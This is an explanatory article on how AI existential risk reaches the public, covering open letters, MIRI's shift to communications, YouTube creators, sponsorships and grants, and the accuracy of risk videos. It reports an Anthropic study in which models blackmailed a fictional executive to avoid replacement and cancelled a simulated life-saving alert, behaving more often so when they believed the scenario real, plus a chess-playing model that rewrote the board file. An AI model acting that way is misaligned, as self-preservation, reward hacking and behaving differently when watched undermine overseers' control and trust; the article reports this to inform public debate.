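# Public communication about AI risk, paid advocacy and public opinion

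## What is AI existential risk, and how did the warning reach the public?

Public communication about AI risk includes the books, news reports, films, online videos and campaigns through which people hear that advanced artificial intelligence could do great harm, and the replies from people who think the danger is overstated. Its most disputed subject is AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Before 2023, researchers, philosophers and a few wealthy donors discussed this possibility mostly among themselves. It has since reached the bestseller lists, the US Senate and YouTube channels with millions of subscribers, and groups on both sides now pay to influence public opinion about it.

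The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines the wider idea of an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important could count under the second part. A world war with conventional weapons would not count, because humanity could recover from it. Most AI scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Campaigners sometimes define superintelligence by its power instead. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants a ban, describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation" on its front page, *Superintelligent AI*, and warns that it could arrive before 2030.

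### The argument and the objections

The argument for the risk begins with several companies trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Engineers train such a system rather than programming it rule by rule. A computer adjusts billions or even trillions of numbers until the system does well at its tasks, and nobody can yet look at those numbers and tell what the finished system will try to achieve. Training favours systems that pursue goals effectively, but it gives engineers no reliable way to choose the goals. Whatever its goal, a system has a better chance of reaching it if nobody can switch it off and if it controls more energy and raw material, some of which people need to stay alive. If the system also plans far better than people do, they would lose a conflict with it, much as a grandmaster loses to a chess program without being able to predict the winning moves.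 In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude from this argument that building such a system would kill everyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites work by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues that describes a slower route without any takeover, in which people gradually lose control of one part of society after another.

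Some critics object to the evidence. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. Nobody can run an experiment that would settle the question, as some of the people giving the warning accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote in its *2024 Communications Strategy* that no demonstration can show the abilities it fears most, because by the time one could, it would be too late. Much of the dispute is therefore about who bears the burden of proof. Other critics object to the warning's effect on public attention.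 Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms of present systems, told Popular Science for *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* (2023) that talk of extinction was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker thought it distracted the public and regulators from biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and computing's harm to the climate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. His reply depends on whether people can worry about present harms and extinction at the same time, which experiments can test.

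People in this debate often cite their p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. These estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who puts the figure at effectively zero. Field found that many AI experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, and attributes part of the disagreement to this. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to study those ideas.

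The largest body of expert estimates comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the result for the plainest version of the question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who answered that version, the median estimate was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. These estimates are not scientific evidence of danger, but with half the respondents putting the chance at 5% or more, the worry is hard to dismiss as a fringe belief.

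Comparing such numbers is risky because the people giving them are often answering different questions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", including through what people and states might do with AI. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that. A single figure still makes a good headline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, and CBS News reported it, noting that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns.

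### From bookshops to open letters

The term p(doom) seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. For years, AI risk was discussed mainly in places like that. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wider readership. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and might take over the world to accomplish its goals. In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban retold the argument for a much larger audience on Wait But Why, in two very long posts with stick-figure drawings. On YouTube, Robert Miles explained the technical problems of AI safety to people who already liked computer science. When Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants in the field, later asked about fifty people to name AI safety creators, all of them thought of Miles first.

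ChatGPT brought the warning to a larger audience. In March 2023, a few months after its release, the Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the early Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and also whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter covered both present and future harms, which the later quarrel between the camps focused on each tends to obscure. Fortune (2023) counted more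 than 1,100 signatures in the first days, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also signed. The total eventually passed 31,000, but the laboratories did not pause.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories asked for no particular law and set no date, so the statement attracted people who would never have agreed on a pause. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

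The center wanted to make it easier to voice such fears and to create "common knowledge" that serious people held them. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. Critics argued that executives who warn that their product might end the world are also telling investors how powerful it is. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote, "They are essentially saying 'hold me back!'" It is unclear from the signatures alone which motive weighed more. The famous names did give newspapers a story, and later that year Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom).

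### The turn to the general public

For about a decade before this, donors had mostly tried to persuade elite institutions, not the public, that existential risk deserved attention. Wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into this effort, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, and it built a supply of trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

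MIRI has written the fullest account of why that changed. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided he had been wrong, and the institute turned to making such systems safe, speaking mostly to people who might do the technical work. In January 2024, in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. Its main reasons were that technical progress looked too slow to prevent disaster, and that the public and policymakers had proved "more receptive to arguments about existential risk from AGI than we expected" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth). The evidence for the second reason was fairly slight: the response to a podcast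 interview, an essay by Yudkowsky that had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the mood at meetings such as Schumer's. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote because she thought the institute could do more by building a research consensus and persuading decision makers inside the laboratories.

In the communications plan that followed in May 2024, MIRI wrote that elected officials want to please their voters, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public asks for it. The institute's goal was a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, which was far outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that politicians can discuss without looking extreme. MIRI wrote of the window, "we want to shatter it". Policymakers remained its main audience, and it sought public support as a way to influence them. ControlAI also addresses both groups,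 and has briefed more than 400 lawmakers while paying YouTube creators to make videos.

Others turned to the public for different reasons. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, came to think that the field now had plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but lacked people to explain it. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public". Cost was another reason. Mox, a workspace that planned a fellowship for video makers, told applicants that a dollar spent on AI safety video bought about 120 minutes of viewing, and called this "attention arbitrage". 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and has moved into video, valued viewers who would not have found it otherwise. But it guessed that an hour of watching was worth somewhere between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour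 spent reading its website, a range so wide that low cost alone is a weak argument for video.

The advocates also disagreed about what to tell this new audience. Many preferred moderate language that would preserve their access to government and industry. MIRI believed that the public was tired of careful messaging and would respond to bluntness. Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read in these circles, observed in 2025 that each side "coincidentally" thought its own honest view was also better public relations. MIRI's own staff disagreed over how lay readers take in the argument, and Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes many false starts at explaining technical ideas "with upsetting implications" to people new to them.

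The May 2024 plan had included "a short, powerful book for general audiences". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, came out on 16 September 2025 and went straight onto the *New York Times* bestseller list. Its cover carried a quote from Urban, whose Wait But Why posts had appeared a decade earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, possibly with exceptions for narrow scientific tools. Reviewers were divided. *The Guardian* found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker brought an old objection to a general readership, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims". The Future of Life Institute also addressed the public that year, with a Statement on Superintelligence. Its more than 134,000 signatories want the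 development of superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

### Who takes part

AI safety groups are nonprofits that work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. They include MIRI, ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Many of their donors and staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Much of the movement's interest and funding has shifted towards AI safety, as Abramovitch notes in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). Two of the most influential donors to AI safety, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were also early investors in Anthropic, which opponents emphasize.

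The AI companies are divided. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) traces the money in the 2026 US elections. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). The network argues that regulation entrenches big firms and helps China. Anthropic gave $40 million to a rival network, Public First, which wants binding rules for the most advanced AI. People on the industry side call the safety groups "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, complains instead that many in the safety movement are too cozy with the companies.

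Critics who stress present harms, such as DAIR, have much less money behind them; Gage says this camp has influence but no political spending. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy says the large sums going to the two richer camps have polarised the field while civil rights problems go unaddressed. Which camps agree depends on the question. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* describes how safety advocates and present-harm critics agree that the industry plays down serious risks, the critics and the industry agree that extinction is a distraction, and safety advocates and the industry agree that AI is advancing very fast. By 2026 there were more than three camps. Gage counts six, including left-wing populists who object to who controls AI and right-wing populists who have turned against data centres.

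Journalists and creators bring the debate about AI risk to the public, and some have ties to AI companies or advocacy groups. The Washington Post noted in its article on the safety movement's work with creators that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Creators, who publish to their own followers on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, do not necessarily share the views of those who pay them. The science communicator Hank Green made a sponsored post with ControlAI for one of his channels, but when asked for his own view, he wrote that he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

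## How do creators explain AI risk, and how accurate are they?

Creators who argue that AI poses an existential risk are speaking to viewers who did not seek out the topic and can leave at any moment. Their choices about what to include affect what millions of viewers believe about the danger.

### The channels

Rational Animations turns essays and scripts about AI safety into cartoons, and had the most views of any channel in Abramovitch's 2025 comparison. Kurzgesagt, which animates all kinds of science and sometimes covers AI, is much bigger. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* said Kurzgesagt's English channel had 24 million subscribers in 2025, and its German and Spanish channels had about two million each.

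AI in Context, the channel that 80,000 Hours launched in 2025, makes cinematic documentaries hosted by Aric Floyd, a former actor. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana and Floyd said they wanted to "inform, entertain, and energize". The first video, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), retells AI 2027, a forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. Its *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* reports 8.9 million by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours later announced that the video had passed 10 million. The average viewer watched 29% of it, or about ten minutes, so far fewer people saw the second half than the view count suggests. A second video, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started calling itself MechaHitler, passed 3 million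 views.

Other channels focus almost entirely on AI risk. Drew Spartz's Species has more than 300,000 subscribers. Its videos average about 18 minutes, according to socialdiscovery.app's *Species*, and tend to present worst-case scenarios. One from May 2026 is titled "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario". Siliconversations also makes AI safety videos, with some funding from the Future of Life Institute, according to *What's going on in video in AI safety these days*.

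General science channels reach the most people who don't already follow AI. SciShow had almost 8.5 million subscribers in August 2026, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. It worked with the Future of Life Institute on *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, and later with ControlAI on "We've Lost Control of AI", which drew 1.8 million views. MinuteEarth, with 3.2 million subscribers, usually explains the natural world. Its video *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All*, by Goldenberg, addresses what a hostile AI could do and lists eight articles and papers for viewers who want to check its claims. Audiences like these have learned to trust the presenters on other subjects, and probably extend some of that trust to what they say about AI.

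### How the videos persuade

The AI in Context team thinks its first video did well partly because "it's a story, so people are compelled to keep watching". A story also makes cause and effect easy to follow, so viewers can see how a race between companies might lead sensible people to take risks that none of them would take alone. But it doesn't show how likely each event is. If a scenario needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening. Other sequences could end just as badly, so an unlikely plot does not make the danger unlikely. Matt Reardon, a critic cited in the retrospective, complained that the AI 2027 video did not really make an argument.

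In its third video, the channel tried to fix this by going through the whole case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but it still used the book's fictional scenario as a frame. One viewer liked the production but could not work out why the AI in the story released a virus or what it gained by doing so. Spartz has also moved away from industry news towards narrative. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "telling stories" about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". Such stories probably do have that effect, whether or not the danger they describe is real.

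Few viewers can judge the technical argument for themselves, so creators often tell them who believes it. A Rational Animations script by a writer who goes by jai starts with the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, but LeCun calls people who see a severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". jai replies that LeCun is "misrepresenting the field" and quotes the heads of three leading laboratories as proof. jai concludes only that nobody can still dismiss the worry as a fringe idea that experts ignore, and the evidence supports that. But the script includes none of LeCun's reasons for thinking the danger is small, so viewers who learn that he is outnumbered still cannot tell whether he is wrong.

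Another Rational Animations script, by Arthur Frost and Miotti, overstates what experts agreed to. Frost writes for the channel, and Miotti's ControlAI partnered on the video. They quote the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, then ask why so many scientists, executives and world leaders "expect this", meaning AIs that could kill everyone. The signatories agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which a person can believe while thinking extinction quite unlikely.

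Frost and Miotti build the rest of their video around a line on a chart. It runs from GPT-2, which could answer short factual questions in 2019, through GPT-3.5, which could write simple software in 2022, to models that could pass PhD-level exams by 2025. They extend the line to a point where AIs design new AIs without human help, which makes it steeper, then to superintelligence, and finally to what they call "incomprehensible machine gods". The chart illustrates well why progress might speed up, but it has no units, so the distance it shows between today's AI and the machine gods is arbitrary. Frost and Miotti do say that they are "not sure" when this would happen and that other futures are possible. They also answer two common doubts, arguing that whether AI "really" thinks matters less than what it can do, and that people have wrongly predicted a limit to its progress for years. Both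 answers have held up well since. But they concern how capable AI will become, and a viewer could accept them and still wonder why a superintelligence would kill anyone. To explain this, Frost and Miotti say that nobody knows how to make such systems want what people want, and compare humanity to an anthill on a building site.

A commenter on the retrospective said the AI 2027 video has a similar weakness and listed the caveats it left out. The forecast depends on its authors' guesses, and critics say its model gives largely the same result whatever data go into it. The forecast also extrapolates from a disputed graph by METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The commenter also cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. That survey is weak evidence now, because it dates from 2025 and AI has since advanced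 much faster than most researchers expected, but viewers still needed to know that the forecast's dates were guesses.

Many videos use a single striking experiment to show that something worrying has already happened. Species has used several, including one in which an algorithm had to design the fastest simulated creature it could and produced a very tall one that fell over. In another, a model that had to beat a strong chess program rewrote the file that stored the positions of the pieces. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The examples get the idea across in seconds, but viewers rarely hear how the researchers set up the test or how many attempts it took.

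Some creators also ask viewers to act. Frost and Miotti end by sending viewers to ControlAI's website, because "every action counts, and we're running out of time". The description under Goldenberg's video opens with a link to ControlAI's campaign and an invitation to "prevent the AI apocalypse". These appeals give worried viewers something to do, but they also attach a policy to a factual claim. Someone could believe in the danger and still think that a ban would fail or that another remedy would work better. The AI in Context team admitted in its retrospective that it wanted viewers to do something but was not sure what.

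### Choosing the words

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research told a group of creators in Berkeley that ordinary people do not talk about "recursive self-improvement" (AI that makes better AI) or "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that pursue objectives of their own). "Those words don't mean anything to them," he said. Ladish had practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. He would explain that he was an AI researcher and then say "I think we might all die", and people wanted to hear more. The sentence is blunt, but it is what he believes and it includes the word "might". His method tested whether strangers would keep talking, not whether they understood or agreed.

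Some creators relate AI to their audience's everyday lives. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her viewers are women, and she mostly talks to them about AI in terms of work.

Titles matter even more, since people use them to decide whether to click. The AI in Context team kept changing its titles and thumbnails, comparing them with YouTube's testing tool, and considered this crucial. It also found that "grabby" words such as "dark reign" did not necessarily do better. Spartz, by contrast, says a Species video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. He did not describe a controlled test, so other things may have helped, but the change is a good case for checking whether a more dramatic title is still accurate.

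### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Anthropic's June 2025 study tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated workplaces. Nolan (2025) described it for Fortune in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. In the best-known scenario, a model working for an invented company read in internal emails that the company was about to replace it and that the man responsible was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or threaten to expose him.

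Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would save an executive's life. Most of the models would cancel it when they both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's.

The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely than the blackmail one. They also argued that similar results across so many companies' models pointed to a fundamental risk in AI agents (systems that act on their own) rather than a quirk of one company's training.

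Spartz's channel published *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, a timestamped list of references apparently for the same video. Much of the narration also survives in a streamer's reaction to it, Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*. Readers can use these two sources to compare the main statements with the study.

| Statement in the Species video | How well it matches the study |
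|---|---|
| Anthropic tested 16 leading models. | Accurate. |
| Claude and Gemini chose blackmail over 95% of the time, and other models around 80%. | Accurate for the five models whose rates Nolan gives, in a scenario with almost no other way out. |
| An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude's rate from 96% to 37%. | The list refers viewers to Anthropic's own tables. This is useful context, because it shows both that wording mattered a great deal and that a direct ban did not stop the behaviour. |
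| "NO ONE told it to do this. The researchers didn't even HINT at it." | Half right. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but the researchers wrote the affair into the emails and removed the alternatives. |
| "The prompts were totally neutral." | Misleading. The prompts may not have mentioned blackmail, but the researchers built the situation to force a choice between failure and harm. |
| An AI "LITERALLY tried to MURDER a company employee". | False as worded. The employee was fictional, and the models cancelled a simulated alert. |

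The numbers were therefore reported accurately, but the setting was not. Even the older title on the source list is wrong, because no AI blackmailed a researcher. The narrator calls the test a "sting operation" and rightly asks whether the researchers might have nudged the models, but then says that they worked hard to avoid any bias. Spartz said he had found the lethal scenario buried in Anthropic's paper, but Nolan's article covers it, and the Species source list cites a Newsweek story about it.

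The experiment is more informative than the word "contrived" suggests. Anthropic looked at whether Claude Opus 4 believed it was in a test. According to the figures that Species cites, the model blackmailed 6.5% of the time when it thought it was in a test and 55% of the time when it thought the scenario was real. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as a model playing along with an obvious test. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* addresses the objection that such scenarios take hundreds of iterations to develop and hardly resemble normal use. Car makers learn from crashing cars into walls, even under conditions that few drivers meet. Such a test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in normal use. A viewer who hears "96%" without the setup will easily mistake it for that rate.

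An accurate account can still be alarming. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the law professor Salib (2025) wrote that "in recent simulations" leading systems had blackmailed their users "or even let them die". The word "simulations" is mainly what keeps that claim true. The title on Asmongold's reaction, by contrast, leaves out the experiment, and a reader who saw only the title would think that a person had nearly died.

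The Species video also predates later findings about the behaviour, so people who watch it today don't hear them. In May 2026 Anthropic traced the behaviour mainly to training on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). If that is right, people who warn about AI by telling stories of murderous machines may be adding to the problem, because their stories are on the internet too. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has got full marks on the test and none resorts to blackmail. But those marks may be weaker evidence than they seem. In its report on Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic notes that the model often said it was being tested, and that the company does not trust the results as a guide to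 "real extreme situations".

### What critics and creators say

Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of how accurate AI-risk videos are. The closest study, *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), measured how much attention AI videos of every kind drew, but not whether they were accurate. Videos about creative and practical uses of AI tended to get more views and likes, while those on controversial and ethical subjects attracted comments. Very technical or future-oriented videos tended to come from channels with fewer subscribers, perhaps because they seemed too abstract. The success of the AI 2027 video suggests that such videos can still draw a large audience if they tell a story.

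Advocates' scores for videos don't measure accuracy either. Abramovitch scored channels for "fidelity of message" by asking how many minutes of a video he would trade for one minute of Robert Miles. Everyone except Miles scored below 0.5. This score reflects how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, and a separate score reflects how closely the message agrees with the scorer's values. A persuasive video that makes a false claim could do well on both.

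Creators' accuracy is hard to judge partly because nobody can fact-check the central claim, a forecast of human extinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is "no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity". Fact-checkers can establish what happened in an experiment or what a statement's signatories signed, but not whether such a forecast is correct. Creators can be accurate about it only if they make clear that it is a forecast.

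Critics say that creators often explain AI risk inaccurately. *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, by a software professional with about four decades of experience, criticizes SciShow, Kurzgesagt and another science YouTuber, Kyle Hill, for treating AI as lethal without evidence, as impossible to stop, and as unlike any earlier technology. The first criticism has some force against titles such as "Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All", though that title does say "could". The second does not fit the campaigning videos well, because Frost and Miotti tell viewers that extinction is avoidable and ask them to help slow AI down. On the third, the critic objects to comparisons with nuclear technology. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers argue about AI risk, records a similar complaint that the nuclear analogy is invalid and brings a fatalistic outlook with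 it.

A narrower attack, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, focuses on the episode "We've Lost Control of AI". It disputes the episode's comparison with the Manhattan Project and its use of an Anthropic test about biological weapons. Critics also object that SciShow quoted the one-sentence statement about extinction but ignored a later call for "red lines" on AI. The later call covers disinformation, unemployment and human rights, and more Nobel laureates signed it. The complaint about selection is fair, because viewers who heard only the first statement got a narrower picture of what worries prominent people, but it is far from showing that anyone lied.

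*Zebras all the way down*, a post on fromjason.xyz, says Hank Green read the 2023 statement almost word for word in his episode but dropped "extinction", so the experts seemed to warn of AI risk in general. If so, the episode understated the warning rather than exaggerating it. More seriously, the post argues that all the episode's points come from three loosely connected organizations, Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, which viewers can't easily notice because Green appears to draw on a wide range of experts.

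Green responded in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants to expose his viewers to a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI company hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Those interviews are on his personal channel, however, so someone who watched only the SciShow episode would have missed them.

The AI in Context team acknowledged the trade-off when it announced its second video, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, saying there were "a million points and counterarguments we could have included, but didn't". The makers had also trimmed the story. Their third video included some of the disagreement. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and also spoke to Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, the congressman Bill Foster and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hold a range of views on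 the book. The makers also told viewers where they disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares. One commenter praised the video but worried that it was too technical for a general audience.

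## Who pays creators to warn about AI?

AI safety groups pay for many of the videos that warn about AI, partly because few people watch the ones they make themselves. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

Paying creators to warn about AI is a form of paid advocacy, in which a group with a position on a public question pays for communication meant to change people's views on it. A sponsor pays for a particular video or post and usually wants a message or a link in return. A grant supports a project or a whole channel, and the funder often has less say over the content. Some programmes instead offer creators training, free housing or a fee per post. In each case it matters who controls the script and whether the payment is disclosed.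 Disclosure means telling the audience that someone paid for the message, and full disclosure includes saying who paid.

### Sponsored videos

ControlAI supported the Rational Animations cartoon about "incomprehensible machine gods" and helped write it. The channel's Arthur Frost and ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, adapted the script from The Compendium, an online text arguing that AI poses an extinction risk. ControlAI then provided "extensive feedback and rounds of iteration". Rational Animations explains this in the post containing the script, but does not state an amount for the support.

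Viewers of the cartoon learn less. At the end, the narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI" for making the explainer possible and invites viewers to join ControlAI's campaign. This identifies the payer but doesn't disclose that the head of the campaign helped write the cartoon's argument. The narrator also says that "this subject has always been important to us", and the channel's earlier cartoons support this, so ControlAI was paying people who already agreed with it to make its case well.

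SciShow's episode with ControlAI, "We've Lost Control of AI", recommends the group at the end, and the video description links to ControlAI's tools for pressuring politicians. The sponsorship was public. In December 2025, months before newspapers took an interest, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) named ControlAI as the episode's funder. How much ControlAI paid and what it asked for in exchange are not public in the same way.

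The essay's main complaint about the SciShow sponsorship is that the "video itself is the advertisement." By contrast, when a technology reviewer talks about iPads and then advertises a screen protector, the sponsor has bought a slot in a video that the channel would have made anyway. The objection is a good one even if every sentence in the SciShow episode is true. Viewers know how to skip or discount a sponsor's slot, but they can't do that when the sponsor's cause is the subject of the whole episode.

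Knowing about the money also changes how Green's omission of the word "extinction" from the 2023 statement looks. The text under the video left the word out too, but the linked ControlAI page used it three times, including in the first sentence. Viewers who followed the link went from a fairly mild warning to a much more frightening one. The essay speculates that this was meant to worry people enough to click but not enough to ask questions, though it allows that Green may have been embarrassed or wanted to spare his audience. There is no evidence for any particular motive.

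Other critics suspect ControlAI of serving the companies it warns about. Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, said that ControlAI had approached him too, and that after looking into the group he came to feel it was acting as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The theory is that frightening talk about AI leads to licensing requirements, which large companies can afford to meet and makers of free, open models cannot. fromjason.xyz agrees with Brown but admits that it is hard to know whom ControlAI speaks for, because its funding is "opaque as far as I can tell".

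A front for the leading AI companies would be unlikely to ask for a ban on developing superintelligence, as ControlAI does, because those companies are trying to build it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the wider accusation by pointing out that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't settle who would profit from a licensing law, since sincere people can support rules that help big firms. A full list of ControlAI's donors would do more to answer Brown than either argument.

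Green was right to describe the statement on extinction as signed by Nobel Prize winners. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it, and both won Nobel Prizes in 2024. The essay also mistakenly says that he was wrong about this and had confused the statement with the later call for "red lines".

In his statement to The Washington Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Green did not dispute the payment. He pointed to his unsponsored interviews with people on different sides and wrote, "I take all of these points of view seriously." As quoted, he did not say whether ControlAI had seen the script or asked for changes. He admitted that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, which shows that the sponsor had not bought his opinion. His doubt may also explain the missing word, if he preferred not to read out a claim he didn't believe. But a viewer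 who took the episode for Green's own assessment would have thought the danger greater than he does.

### Grants and fellowships

Grants usually go to people who already want to make videos about AI risk. Rational Animations told Abramovitch that its grants came to $4,395,132. He had traced $2.785 million of this to Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation (now called Coefficient Giving), and another $400,000 to a charitable fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Robert Miles received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk. Abramovitch found most of these sums in public grant records, so the funders were not hiding them, but few viewers would think to look there. These funders have little need to edit scripts because they can choose channels whose scripts they already like.

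The Future of Life Institute makes such grants through a digital media accelerator. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Washington Post for the report in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the accelerator launched in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. According to the application form, the institute plans to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would spend $1.2 million in a year, or about $40,000 for each of the 30 projects. Not all videos backed by safety groups discuss extinction. Some explain how researchers measure AI's progress or show existing systems behaving in unexpected ways, and some of the creators mostly post about other things. The Post does not report what the 30 grant holders must tell their audiences, or whether the institute reviews their work before publication.

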